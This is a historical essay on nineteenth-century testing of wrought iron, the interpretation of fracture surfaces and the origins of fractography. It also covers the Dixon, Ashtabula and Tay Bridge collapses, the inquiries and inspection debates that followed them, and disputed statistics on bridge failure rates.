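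Robertson reports that Kirkaldy graded Prussian iron plates against those of six Yorkshire works, and that outraged ironmasters threatened to sue. She dates the comparison to 1862, but Kirkaldy's *Results of an experimental inquiry into the relative properties of wrought-iron plates* is dated 1876 and gives the Southwark works as the place of testing, so the later date is almost certainly right. The Prussian plates came from Essen, where Krupp, a regular client of Kirkaldy's, had its works, so the ironmasters had some reason to be suspicious even if the tests were fair.

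Secrecy was a more serious weakness of paid testing than bias. Unwin thought that only public institutions could publish their methods and results in full. By 1888 Berlin, Munich, Vienna and Watertown in the United States had government laboratories. Britain had none, and Unwin knew of no British work as complete as that of Berlin and Munich. He distinguished scientific testing, which is meant to find a material's true properties, from commercial testing, which checks a sample against a more or less arbitrary standard. Kirkaldy did both, but his clients mainly paid for commercial testing.

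Those standards spread through contracts. The Board of Trade's five-ton limit restricted the calculated stress in a bridge but did not require anyone to test the iron. (Ships' chains were an exception, since Parliament passed an Act on the proving of chain cables and anchors in 1864.) A buyer could, however, refuse to pay for iron that failed a stated test. Fidler, in *Notes On Building Construction*, a Victorian handbook, writes that engineers "generally" sent their specimens to Kirkaldy, to other testers or to one of the chain-testing works, because accurate machines were too bulky and expensive for ordinary use.

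The India Office, the government department in London that administered British India, had Kirkaldy draw up a table of minimum results for the iron it bought. These are its requirements for round and square bars:

| Class | Strength, tons per square inch | Contraction of area |
|---|---|---|
| C, which the best Yorkshire iron could meet | 27 | 45% |
| D | 26 | 35% |
| E, for "Best Best" iron | 25 | 30% |
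| F | 24 | 25% |
| G, for ordinary "Best" iron | 23 | 20% |
| Swedish bars | 22 | 60% |

From class C to class G, strength falls by only 15% but contraction falls by more than half. A contract that specified strength alone would hardly have distinguished the best iron from the ordinary. It would also have ranked the Swedish bars last, although they were the most ductile.

Fidler describes two worse tests that buyers also used. Some buyers loaded every piece lightly and rejected any that stretched more than the rest, but this did not measure breaking strength and could strain good iron past its elastic limit. Others rejected any bar that stretched beyond a set amount under a given load, which could exclude tough iron along with weak iron, since both stretch.

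Breaking a few samples avoided these problems but left most pieces untested. For Hammersmith Bridge in London, which opened in 1887, Kirkaldy tested two suspension links from every batch of 50. If five links in a batch were faulty, the chance that both samples were sound was 45/50 × 44/49 = 0.81. Such sampling is good at detecting a batch of poor iron but will usually miss a few bad links in an otherwise sound batch.

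Contracts also required widely varying tests. A magazine article of March 1878, now in the archive Masonic Periodicals, complained that almost every railway company's engineer had a different drop test, with a different weight, height of fall and distance between supports. Kirkaldy campaigned for standard specifications so that makers could work to one set of figures. A company that preferred cheap iron could still buy it untested. Kirkaldy's laboratory had been open for almost fourteen years when the Tay Bridge fell, but he tested parts of the bridge only after the collapse.

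### What a break can show

Kirkaldy kept the broken samples and displayed them on the upper floors as a "museum of fractures". People had judged iron by its breaks for centuries. In 1722 the French scientist Réaumur sorted iron into seven classes by how its broken surface looked, and compared the bright facets of one class to "little mirrors" (Lynch and Moutsos, *A Brief History of Fractography*). By the 1850s people usually took a fibrous break, with threads like torn wood, as a sign of good, tough iron, and a crystalline break, with glittering grains, as a sign of bad, brittle iron.

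Kirkaldy found that the rule left out how the iron had broken. In the 1862 book, which Fidler quotes, he concluded that wrought iron always looked crystalline when it broke suddenly and fibrous when it broke gradually. The iron's quality determined whether the crystals or fibres were fine or coarse. A bar that contained both hard and soft iron could show both appearances, because the hard part snapped while the soft part was still stretching. With at least some kinds of iron, he could make broken pieces of the same bar look completely different by changing their shape or the way he loaded them.

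All solid iron consists of crystals. Under a slow pull, the crystals in wrought iron have time to stretch into threads. In a sudden break they split across, leaving flat faces that reflect light.

Kirkaldy could produce a crystalline or a fibrous break on demand by changing how he broke the iron, which removed the main evidence for the belief that iron crystallises in service. Engineers would compare the crystalline break in an old axle with the fibrous break they got by pulling apart a new bar of the same iron, and infer that years of vibration had changed the metal. But the axle and the bar had broken in different ways, so they could look different even if the metal was identical. A fairer test would be to cut a bar from the old axle, away from the break, and pull it slowly. A fibrous break would show that the iron had not changed. Rankine had raised a similar objection in 1843, but he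 had to rely on axles that had already failed.

But his "invariably" was too strong. Buyers of bolts for armoured forts tested them by dropping a one-ton weight 30 feet so that it jerked the bolt lengthways. A good 3-inch bolt broke after six or seven blows, and the specification required the break to be "silky fibrous, not crystalline in any degree". If sudden blows always gave a crystalline break, no bolt could have passed. The bolts probably stretched a little at each blow, so the distinction between sudden and gradual breaks was less sharp than he made it.

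### Why the old belief survived

Sixteen years after Kirkaldy's book, the article of March 1878 still said that vibration could turn fibrous iron granular, as in the rods of suspension bridges. In 1950 the American metallurgist Carl Zapffe noted in *The insides of metals* that "many old hands" still said that steel had "crystallized" after a bath in acid, although steel cannot recrystallise below red heat.

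This is partly because Kirkaldy had not explained fatigue. His samples broke under a single pull or a few blows, while axles broke after years of turning. Lynch and Moutsos describe a broken axle that an engineer named Glynn sketched in the early 1840s. It was smooth and "crystalline" around the rim, with blue and purple tints, and fibrous in the middle. A fatigue crack had grown slowly inwards from the surface before the remaining iron tore apart. Kirkaldy's rule implied nearly the reverse, that the rim had broken suddenly and the middle gradually. An engineer examining such an axle had good reason to doubt that the rule covered it, and crystallisation was the explanation he already knew.

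The belief that old axles turn brittle also led to some sensible behaviour. Someone who holds it will retire axles after a certain mileage, which is a reasonable precaution against fatigue too. The belief would have done more harm in design, because an engineer who blames the iron has no reason to round off the sharp corner where the crack began.

### Microscopes and the name "fractography"

To settle the matter, somebody had to watch a crack form under a microscope. Henry Clifton Sorby, an English scientist, had studied minerals by grinding slices so thin that light passed through them. *Fractography as a Mineralogical Technique* (Zapffe, Worden and Zapffe, 1951) describes how this failed with metals, which are opaque, and led him to another method. In the 1860s he polished a flat metal surface, etched it with acid and looked at the light it reflected. The acid attacks some parts of the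 surface more than others, so the crystals become visible. The Engineering Hall of Fame credits Kirkaldy with pioneering this technique, but Sorby has the better claim to pioneering its use with a microscope.

The German engineer Adolf Martens developed the method further. According to Helmerich and Portella (2014), in *Adolf Martens and his contribution to materials engineering*, he came to it from a job with a railway company, and his papers of 1878 to 1889 laid its foundations. By 1884 he was in charge of the materials testing laboratory in Berlin. He also examined broken surfaces directly, and in 1887 he recorded ridges on a broken steel bar that fanned out from where the crack had started. Investigators still use such ridges to trace a break back to its origin.

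After that, most researchers gave up on broken surfaces and studied polished sections instead. A strong lens has to come very close to its object and keeps only a thin layer in focus, so a jagged break is hard to examine. Polishing solves this by making the surface flat, but it also removes the break.

In 1903, 41 years after Kirkaldy's book, James Alfred Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey published a study of fatigue in Swedish iron. They rotated polished samples under load, which bent them back and forth, and stopped at intervals to look at the same crystals under the microscope. Fine dark lines appeared across some of the crystals, where thin layers of metal had slid over one another. With more cycles these slip bands multiplied and broadened, and some turned into cracks that joined up from crystal to crystal. The iron had been crystalline from the start, and repeated loading made its crystals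 slip and then crack. This is strong evidence against the theory that iron becomes crystalline in service.

Zapffe revived the close study of broken surfaces. In 1938 he began research in Ohio on how gases affect metals, and noticed that hydrogen greatly changed how a broken surface looked. While his supervisor was out, he pushed an expensive lens right up to a rough break and found that he could see detail inside single crystals. He then built a microscope stage that tilted a broken chip until one small facet lay square to the lens. The first detailed pictures at high magnification came out in 1943.

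Zapffe and a colleague, M. Clogg, named the technique "fractography" in a paper circulated in 1944 and published in 1945. *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials* quotes their definition, "the micrographic study of cleavage facets on fractured metal specimens". Engineers now use the word more broadly for studying a part's broken surface to work out how it failed.

Fractography became a discipline through research on gases in metals, not through the railway accidents of the 1840s or the bridge failures of the 1870s. People studied broken surfaces in both decades, and Rankine did it well, but they had no agreed method or name for it, and many drew the wrong conclusion. The discipline soon found an urgent use in the Second World War, when more than forty welded American ships broke completely in two. At a magnification of 1,250, Zapffe could see a clear difference between tough ship steel,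 whose broken crystals looked as rough as coral, and brittle steel of similar composition, whose crystals had split almost flat. In 1950 he still thought it too early to apply this finding to the ships.

Fatigue breaks took a little longer to understand. In 1950 Zapffe and his colleague Worden saw fine parallel lines on a fatigue break in an aluminium alloy, but took them for part of the metal's internal structure. In 1958 Ryder showed that each line marked how far the crack had advanced in one load cycle. He changed the load briefly after every 18 equal cycles, and found 18 small lines between each pair of larger ones. Under the right conditions, an investigator could now estimate from the break how many cycles a crack had taken to grow. If the lines are a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the crack needed about a thousand cycles to advance by one millimetre.

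## American bridge collapses and the lack of public inspection, 1873 to 1887

By 1871 an American railway could order a sound iron bridge from a printed specification, though no law required anyone to buy on such terms. On 1 March that year Clarke, Reeves and Company, a bridge builder in Pennsylvania, issued what seems to have been the first general specification for iron railway bridges. *History of Early Bridge Specifications* (McKeel and Miller, 2006) reprints its terms. The company's bridges would carry two coupled locomotives, followed by loaded coal cars, at 30 miles an hour, with no more than 10,000 pounds of tension on any square inch of iron (about 4.5 British tons, slightly stricter than the Board of Trade's limit of five). A sample bar had to bear at least 55,000 pounds per square inch, which gives a factor of safety of 5.5, and its cross-section had to shrink by 25% where it broke.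 The company therefore promised ductility as well as strength, as Kirkaldy had recommended.

### Dixon, 1873

In 1868 the city council of Dixon, Illinois, asked for bids for a toll bridge over the Rock River. Eleven companies offered 45 designs, at prices from $15,000 for a wooden bridge to $50,000 for an iron one, according to Griggs (2020), in *Bridge Failure in Dixon, Illinois*. The council chose an iron truss patented by Lucius Truesdell, partly for its "comeliness". A truss is a frame of straight bars, usually joined in triangles, that carries loads like a deep beam but uses much less metal.

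The best American designers made each load pass through as few bars as possible, so that they could calculate the force in each one. Truesdell instead added bars, expecting them to share the strain, and no method of the time could show whether they did. His trusses also stood 15 feet high with no bracing between their tops, and he relied on posts that widened towards the bottom to keep the trusses upright.

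The city engineer, L. Stanton, opposed the design and later advised the council to reject the bridge because Truesdell had not followed the specification. The council dismissed him before the bridge was complete. Another Truesdell bridge, at Elgin in the same state, fell in December 1868. Its owners rebuilt it, and it fell again the next July. Dixon's bridge opened in January 1869, between those two collapses, after holding a test load of at least 45 tons of wagons, stone, flour and bystanders.

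On 4 May 1873, about 200 people crowded onto one sidewalk of the bridge to watch a baptism in the river. The bridge gave way, and the truss toppled onto them, trapping many under the ironwork. Griggs counts 46 deaths, 37 of them women. Shaw Local's *A piece of Dixon history* (2026) also reports 46 deaths, along with 56 injuries.

Truesdell protested that each span had held 200,000 pounds in the test and had then fallen with less than 15,000 on it. He suggested that somebody could have loosened the bolts. His first figure is more than double the test load that Griggs reports, and his second is probably too low for 200 people, but he was right that the bridge had carried far more than the weight that destroyed it. The position of the weight probably made the difference. Wagons on the roadway press on both trusses, whereas the crowd stood along one edge. Griggs agrees with a witness who said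 that the uneven load pushed the bridge out of the vertical, and a test with wagons was unlikely to reveal that weakness.

A coroner's jury, formed three days after the collapse, found that the council had "erred in judgment" in choosing the design. Charles Macdonald, a leading bridge engineer, wrote to the local newspaper advising the city to hire a competent engineer for the replacement, let him write a detailed specification, and compare all the bids against it. Dixon had an engineer in 1868, but the council used its authority to overrule him.

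### Ashtabula, 1876

The next major collapse involved a railway company with engineers of its own. Its president, Amasa Stone, had built many successful Howe trusses, in which timber takes the compression and iron rods take the tension. In 1865 he used the same form, but entirely in iron, for a 157-foot span over Ashtabula Creek in Ohio. Griggs's *Ashtabula Bridge Failure* puts the cost at $75,000. Joseph Tomlinson, who made the drawings, told Stone that the braces were too weak, and Stone fired him. Charles Collins, another of the company's engineers, later testified that he thought the bridge "rather an experiment".

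The bridge collapsed under an express train in a snowstorm on the night of 29 December 1876. The carriages fell about 70 feet and caught fire. Griggs gives a death toll of 80, while a committee of the Ohio legislature put it between 80 and 100.

The legislature appointed that committee within three days, and the three engineers who advised it reported on 30 January 1877. They found that the parts in tension were very strong and the parts in compression very weak. Stone had made each brace and the long top member of the truss from several iron beams laid side by side but not joined along their length. A slender bar under compression tends to bow sideways and give way well before the metal crushes. Each beam could bow separately, and joining them along their length would have made them far stiffer.

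The engineers calculated that riveting narrow diagonal plates across each group of beams would have multiplied the factor of safety by five in the braces and by ten in the top member. In *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), the American engineer George Vose gives factors as low as 1.2 and 1.6 for some parts, even with the train standing still. Multiplying the lower of these by five gives 6, the factor Vose expected of a good railway bridge. The repair would have been cheap, and the engineers thought a bridge joined this way could have been built with much less iron.

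The full committee concluded that the bridge fell under an ordinary load because of defects in its original construction, and that careful inspection could have revealed them at any time. The coroner's jury agreed and held the railway company alone responsible for failing to inspect the bridge properly in eleven years of use.

Macdonald, who studied the wreck for the American Society of Civil Engineers, was kinder to Stone. He argued that very few people knew how to build iron railway bridges in 1865 and that Stone had made an honest attempt to improve on existing practice. He also wanted more experiments on iron bars in compression. He traced the first break to a cast-iron lug, a projecting block that held the beams in place. An air hole that no inspector could have seen from outside ran across half the lug's section.

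This weakens the committee's finding somewhat, because an inspector in 1865 would have had less experience to go on, and no inspector could have found every flaw. But an engineer could have calculated the strength of the slender braces from the drawings. Macdonald thought any well-known bridge engineer of 1877 would have called the bridge unsafe, and Alfred Boller, another engineer, thought an expert would have needed less than five minutes to do so. So engineers knew enough to condemn the bridge by the time it fell, though perhaps not when Stone designed it.

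The committee attached a bill to its report. According to an 1877 newspaper dispatch, *The Ashtabula Bridge*, it specified how builders should construct bridges of different spans. Vose writes that the bill set the loads every bridge had to carry and the maximum stress allowed in its iron. It also provided for a state inspector, who would check the plans before construction and the bridge itself during and after the work. The inspector would have to pass an examination by members of the Society and would earn up to $3,000 a year. The bill never became law. The legislature briefly paid for some examinations, and then the matter lapsed.

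### The engineers' committee and its load table

The Society had already begun its own inquiry. Three weeks after the Dixon collapse, its annual convention resolved to appoint a committee on how to prevent such accidents. Vose dates the appointment to 1875, but that is probably the date of the committee's report. Eads, Smith and colleagues published the report in the Society's *Transactions* that year.

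A majority of the members recommended these minimum loads for highway bridges, in pounds per square foot of floor:

| Class of bridge | Span up to 60 feet | 60–100 feet | 100–200 feet | 200–400 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cities, suburbs and large rivers | 100 | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| B: manufacturing districts | 100 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| C: country roads | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The loads get lighter as the span gets longer, presumably because a crowd is less likely to fill a long bridge. Heavier loads were possible. Stoney, a Dublin engineer, packed 58 people into 57 square feet, a load of nearly 150 pounds per square foot. Vose also pointed out that snow and ice could add up to 20 pounds per square foot, which is two-fifths of the allowance for a 150-foot country bridge. The factor of safety had to cover any load above the allowance.

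The table would have asked far more of the Dixon bridge than its opening test did. Each span was 132 feet long and 28 feet wide, including the sidewalks. As a bridge over a large river it belonged in class A, so each span should have been designed for

132 × 28 × 75 = 277,200 pounds

The test load of 45 tons was about a third of that, even if all of it stood on one span. If the 200 spectators averaged 120 pounds each, they weighed 24,000 pounds in total, less than a tenth of the same figure.

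For railway bridges, the committee recommended a limit of 10,000 pounds per square inch for wrought iron in tension, the same figure that Clarke, Reeves and Company had used in 1871. The members could largely agree on what made a bridge strong enough, but not on how to make people build to that standard. According to Griggs, they submitted four separate reports. Vose describes three remedies:

- James Eads and Charles Shaler Smith wanted each state to appoint an expert, approved by the Society, who would examine all plans, inspect the work and investigate every accident.
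- Thomas Clarke and Julius Adams wanted the Society's standard to become the legal one. If a bridge turned out to be weaker, a court would treat that as evidence of the owner's negligence. Builders would also have to deposit sworn plans with the Society before a bridge opened.
- Boller and Macdonald hoped to keep the correct standard before the public until voters demanded the necessary laws.

Clarke and Adams opposed state inspectors because they expected politicians to choose them. They argued that a bad inspector would be worse than none, because the owner of an unsafe bridge could use his approval to escape much of the legal blame. This worry was reasonable, as the record of the state railway commissions later showed. But their own plan would mostly have taken effect after a collapse, when a court could assign blame, and like state inspection, it needed a new law. Twelve years after the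 report, Vose was still describing all of these remedies as proposals.

### The federal board and its machine

The federal government paid for tests of metal, but not for inspections of bridges. In an act of 3 March 1875 Congress set up a board to test iron, steel and other metals. An earlier *Special Message* from President Grant describes the board's purpose as measuring the strength of all metals and preparing tables for builders. The board's members came from the army, the navy and civilian life, and only the secretary was paid. Willamette Farmer's *Test of American Iron and Steel*, a newspaper article of June 1875, explains why the tests were needed. American engineers had almost nothing but an English formula for the strength of iron in compression. Few could afford their own experiments, and companies that ran them usually did not share the results.

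In June 1875 the board ordered a testing machine with a capacity of 400 tons from A. H. Emery of New York. In *An act making appropriations for sundry civil expenses of the Government*, dated 31 July 1876, Congress told the board to stop work in mid-1877. The act came before the machine was ready and five months before the Ashtabula collapse.

In another *Special Message*, on 30 January 1877, Grant asked Congress to continue the board and give it $40,000. He cited Ashtabula as a disaster that better knowledge of iron and of "the best modes of construction" might have prevented. He also argued that private firms could not do the work, because it was expensive and because the results needed the authority of people with no stake in them. The same objection applied to Kirkaldy's paid tests in London.

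Grant was partly right, because better data on iron in compression would have helped a designer in 1865, as Macdonald also thought. But the Ohio engineers reported that same day that a few riveted plates would have made the bridge safe, and they worked this out without the new machine. Better data would have done little to help a company that ignored its own engineer and then failed to inspect its bridge.

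The board no longer existed by April 1880, when President Rutherford Hayes called it "the late board" in a *Special Message*. By then its machine was at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts, and Emery was asking Congress to cover what he had spent beyond the contract price.

Holley describes the trials in *The United States Testing Machine At Watertown Arsenal* (1879). He was a member of the board, so his enthusiasm is not surprising, but the results are impressive. The machine pulled a wrought-iron link about 5 inches thick until it snapped at 722,800 pounds. To see whether the recoil had damaged the weighing parts, the operators then tested a horsehair and measured its strength as 1 pound.

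The broken link also supports Kirkaldy's case for testing full-sized parts. It measured 5.04 inches across before the test, an area of 19.95 square inches, so its strength was

722,800 ÷ 19.95 = 36,200 pounds per square inch

Clarke, Reeves and Company required a strength of at least 55,000 pounds per square inch from a bar 1½ inches thick. The link had narrowed to 4.98 inches where it broke, a contraction of only 2.4%, while the company required 25%. Holley called the iron "hard", but a single link is weak evidence about the rest.

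Congress kept the machine running long after the board ended, but it did not make anyone inspect bridges. The War Department's *Report of the Tests of Metals and Other Materials* (1911) covers the machine's work in the year to June 1910, by which time the law required such reports to Congress. Invention & Technology's *Watertown Arsenal* calls the arsenal the first major engineering testing laboratory in the United States and credits its tests with helping to set standards for iron, steel and concrete.

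### Vose's explanation

Ten years after Ashtabula, Vose wrote that there was "absolutely no law, no control, no inspection" in the country that could prevent an unsafe bridge. He was campaigning to change the law, and had presented the substance of the book to the Massachusetts legislature, so he had reason to put the case strongly. Taken literally, the statement goes too far, because twenty-five states had railway commissions and some of them inspected bridges, though Vose complained that their inspections did not work.

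Some commissioners earned only $500 a year, and many owed their posts to politics. In one state, the commissioners recommended removing a bridge every year from 1874 to 1877. When the public protested in 1878, the commissioners ran an engine over it and pronounced it "safe for the present". Massachusetts was probably better than most, since Vose praised its commissioners for their advice on bridge floors. Yet on 14 March 1887 a railway bridge in Boston collapsed under a commuter train, killing 23 people. Neither the states nor the owners even pretended to inspect highway bridges.

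Vose blamed cheap contracts first. Anyone could open a bridge works, and travelling agents sold bridges to towns using printed specifications that required the town to pay without committing the company to anything. Even an explicit guarantee could be worthless. The company that built a highway bridge at Groveland, Massachusetts, in 1871 and 1872 promised that it would carry 3,000 pounds per foot. Vose calculated that this load would have put 50,000 pounds on each square inch of iron, which could safely bear at most 15,000. One span fell in January 1881 under a single team of horses and a little snow.

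The buyers usually could not tell a good bridge from a bad one. Vose describes county commissioners who wanted a noted engineer to supervise a new bridge. When the engineer told them the design was unsafe, they built it without him and later cited the still-standing bridge as proof that he was wrong. Other commissioners trusted a proof load. One company tested a 122-foot span with 58,000 pounds, less than a quarter of what it had guaranteed, and the commissioners were satisfied. The same company had built an almost identical bridge and tested it with almost the same load, and that bridge fell within ten years under about half the test load. Vose thought that "five minutes of honest arithmetic" would have condemned it on the day it was finished.

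The public took notice only when people died. In February 1879 a 110-foot span at Wilmington, Illinois, fell under a train of empty coal cars. Nobody was hurt, and Vose found no comment on it. That November a span at St Charles, Missouri, collapsed, and seventeen cattle cars fell 80 feet into the river, killing four men. Newspapers outside the state did not discuss the cause. One editor declined to expose a dangerous bridge in New England because it would not interest his readers. Less than a month later he gave three columns to a bridge disaster in Scotland and asked why nobody could tell in advance whether a bridge was safe.

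This account fits Groveland well and Dixon fairly well, although the Dixon council had not chosen the cheapest bid. It does not fit Ashtabula, where an experienced builder spent $75,000 on a bridge for his own railway, one of the best managed in the country. The company had strong financial reasons to keep the bridge safe, and the collapse cost it more than half a million dollars in damages. Vose calculated that this sum could have paid six inspectors $5,000 a year each, permanently, which is correct if the money earned 6% interest. In all three cases, nobody outside the deal could stop it. In Britain, the Board of Trade could at least delay the opening of a new railway.

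Vose was also too confident in inspection. He opened by claiming that an efficient system would easily detect nearly all dangerous defects, but his own account of the railway bridge at Tariffville, Connecticut, is a counterexample. The bridge's iron rods carried up to 22,000 pounds per square inch, and tests after the collapse showed that they began to deform permanently at 19,000. An inspector could not have learned this by looking at the rods. Vose concluded that only a proper specification, with tests of the iron, would have prevented the disaster. A railway in Cincinnati already required its iron to bear 25,000 pounds without permanent deformation, a test the Tariffville rods would have failed.

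### Did a quarter of the bridges fall?

There is no known count of bridges behind Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that about 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. They cite the historian David McCullough, who wrote in a footnote to *The Great Bridge*, his book about the Brooklyn Bridge, that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". A blog post, *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020), quotes the footnote.

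The figure of forty bridges a year matches Vose, who may be its source. He wrote that more than 200 railway bridges had broken down in ten years, and that bridge builders put the number of highway bridges at no less than 200. Together that makes 400, or forty a year. He thought the highway figure was much too low, but admitted that nobody knew the true one. It is also unclear which ten years he meant. His book came out in 1887, but he had published most of it earlier, and he calls the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879 "recent", so he may have meant roughly the 1870s.

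Vose never says how many bridges there were, so his figures cannot give a failure rate. The later versions each imply a total.

| Version | Claim | Total implied |
|---|---|---|
| Vose, 1887 | At least 40 bridges fell each year | None |
| McCullough's footnote | About 40 fell each year in the 1870s, or one in four built | 160 built each year, or 1,600 in the decade |
| USENIX computing talk, 2002 | A quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s | 800, if Vose's 200 railway bridges were all iron trusses |
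| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade | 1,600 built in the decade, if all 400 that fell were new |

A total of 1,600 looks much too small. It has to include every railway and highway bridge built in the country in ten years, yet Vose mentions a single company that had built hundreds of highway bridges. If the true number were, say, 16,000, 400 collapses would be 2.5% of it.

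McCullough may have meant only that one bridge fell for every four built. That would be a different claim, because many of the fallen bridges were older. If a county with 1,000 bridges builds eight and loses two in one year, one bridge has fallen for every four built, but only 0.2% of the county's bridges have fallen. Dalrymple and colleagues' wording rules out this reading, since it counts only bridges that were both built and lost in the 1870s. It would exclude the decade's two most famous collapses, because the Ashtabula bridge dated from 1865 and Dixon's opened in 1869.

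The 2002 talk narrowed the claim to iron truss railway bridges, which makes it even harder to support. Vose states that a dozen wooden bridges fell for every iron one. On that ratio, only about 15 of his 200 fallen railway bridges were iron, and if those were a quarter of all iron railway bridges, the whole country had only about 60. His ratio is doubtful, however, because he writes elsewhere that most of the highway bridges that fell were new and made of iron.

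Forty collapses a year is a believable rough estimate, though probably low. The one-in-four figure has no such support, and neither does the more than sixtyfold improvement implied by Dalrymple and colleagues' comparison with modern bridges. Calculating a real failure rate would require a list of the bridges standing in a given year and a record of which ones fell. Vose wrote in 1887 that nobody had ever properly inspected most of the bridges in the country.

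## The Tay Bridge collapse and the spread of standard tests, 1879 to 1914

Britain inspected new railway bridges, and in February 1878 Major-General Hutchinson of the Board of Trade spent three days inspecting Thomas Bouch's Tay Bridge, then the longest railway bridge in the world. It carried a single track for about two miles across the estuary at Dundee, in Scotland. Its 13 largest spans, known as the high girders, stood over the ships' channel, and most were 245 feet long. Trains ran inside these girders but on top of the others.

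Bouch had planned brick piers, but the bedrock was much deeper than his trial borings had suggested, so he changed to lighter piers of open ironwork. Each pier under the high girders had six cast-iron columns, with horizontal struts and diagonal ties of wrought iron to keep them upright. The ties were flat bars bolted to lugs, small projections that the foundry cast in one piece with the columns.

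### An inspection in good weather

Hutchinson tested the bridge with six goods engines weighing 426 tons in total, about three and a half times as much as the 120-ton train that later fell. The engines crossed at up to 40 miles an hour. The girders passed easily, and the official inquiry into the collapse found no fault with them or with the foundations. Hutchinson set a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, and passenger trains began running on 1 June 1878.

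The engines pressed down on the bridge, whereas wind pushes it sideways, and the weather was good on all three days. Hutchinson wrote that he would like, if possible, to see a train cross in a high wind, but he passed the bridge without waiting for one. It would have been hard to imitate a gale with weights. Henry Law, the engineer who later examined the wreck for the inquiry, put the surface that one high girder and a train offered to the wind at 3,750 square feet, after allowing for the parts that sheltered each other. Even a modest pressure of 10 pounds per square foot would therefore push sideways with a force of

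3,750 × 10 ÷ 2,240 = 16.7 tons

at the top of a pier. A much heavier load of engines would not have helped either. Unwin warned that an extreme proof load can damage a bridge or a boiler without anyone being able to detect the injury at the time.

A calculation could have covered the wind, but the Board did not ask for one. In October 1869 Bouch wrote to ask Colonel Yolland, one of its inspectors, whether he had to allow for wind on open lattice girders of up to 200 feet. Yolland answered three days later that "we do not take the force of the wind into account" for such spans, according to *Court of Inquiry Findings* on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages. Bouch later lengthened the high girders from 200 feet to 245 to save the cost of a pier, which took them beyond the limit in Yolland's answer. The letters also concerned girders, while the failure was in the piers.

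### The collapse and the court of inquiry

On the evening of Sunday 28 December 1879, a storm was blowing almost at right angles to the bridge. A passenger train entered the high girders at about a quarter past seven, and all 13 of their spans fell into the river with the train inside them. Nobody survived. There were 59 known victims, though the inquiry, working from tickets collected before the crossing, believed about 75 people had been on board.

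The Board of Trade appointed a court of inquiry on 31 December. Its chairman, Henry Rothery, was a lawyer by training and the government's commissioner for shipwrecks. The other members were Yolland and William Barlow, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. Both had advised the Board on steel. Yolland was a poor choice because he had given Bouch the advice about wind. *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge disaster inquiry* (2024) examines what it calls the "inherent unfairness" of the procedure.

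The witnesses described very bad workmanship. The walls of some columns were half an inch thicker on one side than the other. The foundry filled holes in the castings with "Beaumont egg", a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack that looked like metal when rubbed. Bouch had spent more than £9,000 on inspection but could not produce anyone who had inspected the castings for him. Law thought every column should have carried the mark of the person who passed it.

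The bracing was also loose. Iron wedges were supposed to hold each tie tight, but Law's report, which the Board of Trade printed in 1880, found that the wedges pressed on only about a fifth of the area they needed. Henry Noble, who looked after the bridge for Bouch, was a bricklayer with no experience of ironwork. In October 1878 he heard ties chattering and began to pack the loose joints with pieces of iron. He said he had packed about 100 of more than 4,000 joints. He did not tell Bouch, and the packing may have fixed some piers in a distorted shape.

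Nobody could establish what wind pressure Bouch had designed for. William Pole and Allan Stewart, who made calculations for his side, said 20 pounds per square foot with the usual margin of safety. Bouch said he had assumed 10 and made no special allowance. He had relied on advice that George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, gave in 1873 about a proposed bridge over the Firth of Forth. Airy had written that gusts might reach 40 pounds locally but would average about 10 over a span of 1,600 feet. Airy told the court that this advice did not apply to the Tay, where a gust could cover an entire span. The Open University's *5.14 Questions remain and myths persist* notes that the court never saw any original design calculations.

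The court reported in two parts at the end of June 1880. Rothery found the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and mainly blamed Bouch. Barlow and Yolland agreed that the bracing and its fastenings had been too weak for the gale, but thought that blaming individuals was outside their task. In July, the Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports* said that the three members agreed on what they had found but disagreed about what they ought to mention. Petroski records that Bouch died four months after the court reported, aged 58.

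They also disagreed about who should make a rule about wind. Engineers had resisted binding rules in 1849, but the two engineers now wanted the Board of Trade to make one, because neither the Board nor the profession had a rule for wind. Rothery, the lawyer, thought engineers should settle it among themselves, as he believed the French and Americans had done with allowances of 55 and 50 pounds.

### What Kirkaldy's tests found

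Law collected unbroken joints from the wreck and sent them to David Kirkaldy in Southwark, who pulled them apart slowly in his testing machine. *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited* (Martin and MacLeod, 2004) compares his results with the strength the parts should have had.

| Part | Load at failure |
|---|---|
| Five complete joints, which broke at the lug | 20.5 to 25.1 tons, average 22.2 |
| Tie bars tested without the lugs | average 25.6 tons |
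| Tie bar, as designed | 32.5 tons |
| Pair of lugs, calculated from the strength of the iron | 59 tons |

The iron itself was reasonably good. Samples that Kirkaldy cut from the columns broke at about 9.1 tons per square inch on average. Open University's *5.9 Mechanical tests by David Kirkaldy* shows how to get from there to the strength of a joint. Each lug was about 4.5 inches across and 1 inch thick, with a hole 1.25 inches wide for the bolt. A joint had two lugs, so the iron that had to break was

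2 × (4.5 − 1.25) × 1 = 6.5 square inches

and the joint should have held 6.5 × 9.1 = 59 tons. It actually held 22.2, less than two-fifths of that.

The bolt hole probably caused the loss of strength, but there are two explanations of how. The Open University course notes that stress at the edge of a round hole is about three times the average. An average of 22 ÷ 6.5 = 3.4 tons per square inch therefore becomes about 10 at the edge, enough to start a crack. Martin and MacLeod blame the shape of the hole. The foundry had cast the holes instead of drilling them, so they tapered from 1.25 inches on one face to 1.125 on the other. The bolt pressed on the narrow end, which bent the lug as well as pulling on it. They calculate that the load needed to be only 0.28 inches off-centre to account for the whole loss of strength.

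Either effect alone would be enough. If both had acted in full, the joints would have broken at about 59 ÷ (3 × 2.67) = 7.4 tons, so at least one of the estimates is too high. Which one hardly matters to a designer, because drilling the holes straight would have removed the taper, and testing one joint would have revealed the effect of the hole.

The weak joints also reduced the margin of safety in the Board's limit of five tons per square inch for wrought iron. A tie had a cross-section of 1.625 square inches, so the limit allowed it to carry 1.625 × 5 = 8.1 tons. The factor of safety was 32.5 ÷ 8.1 = 4 based on the strength of the bar, but only 22.2 ÷ 8.1 = 2.7 based on the strength of the average joint. Tests of the bar alone could not have revealed the lower figure.

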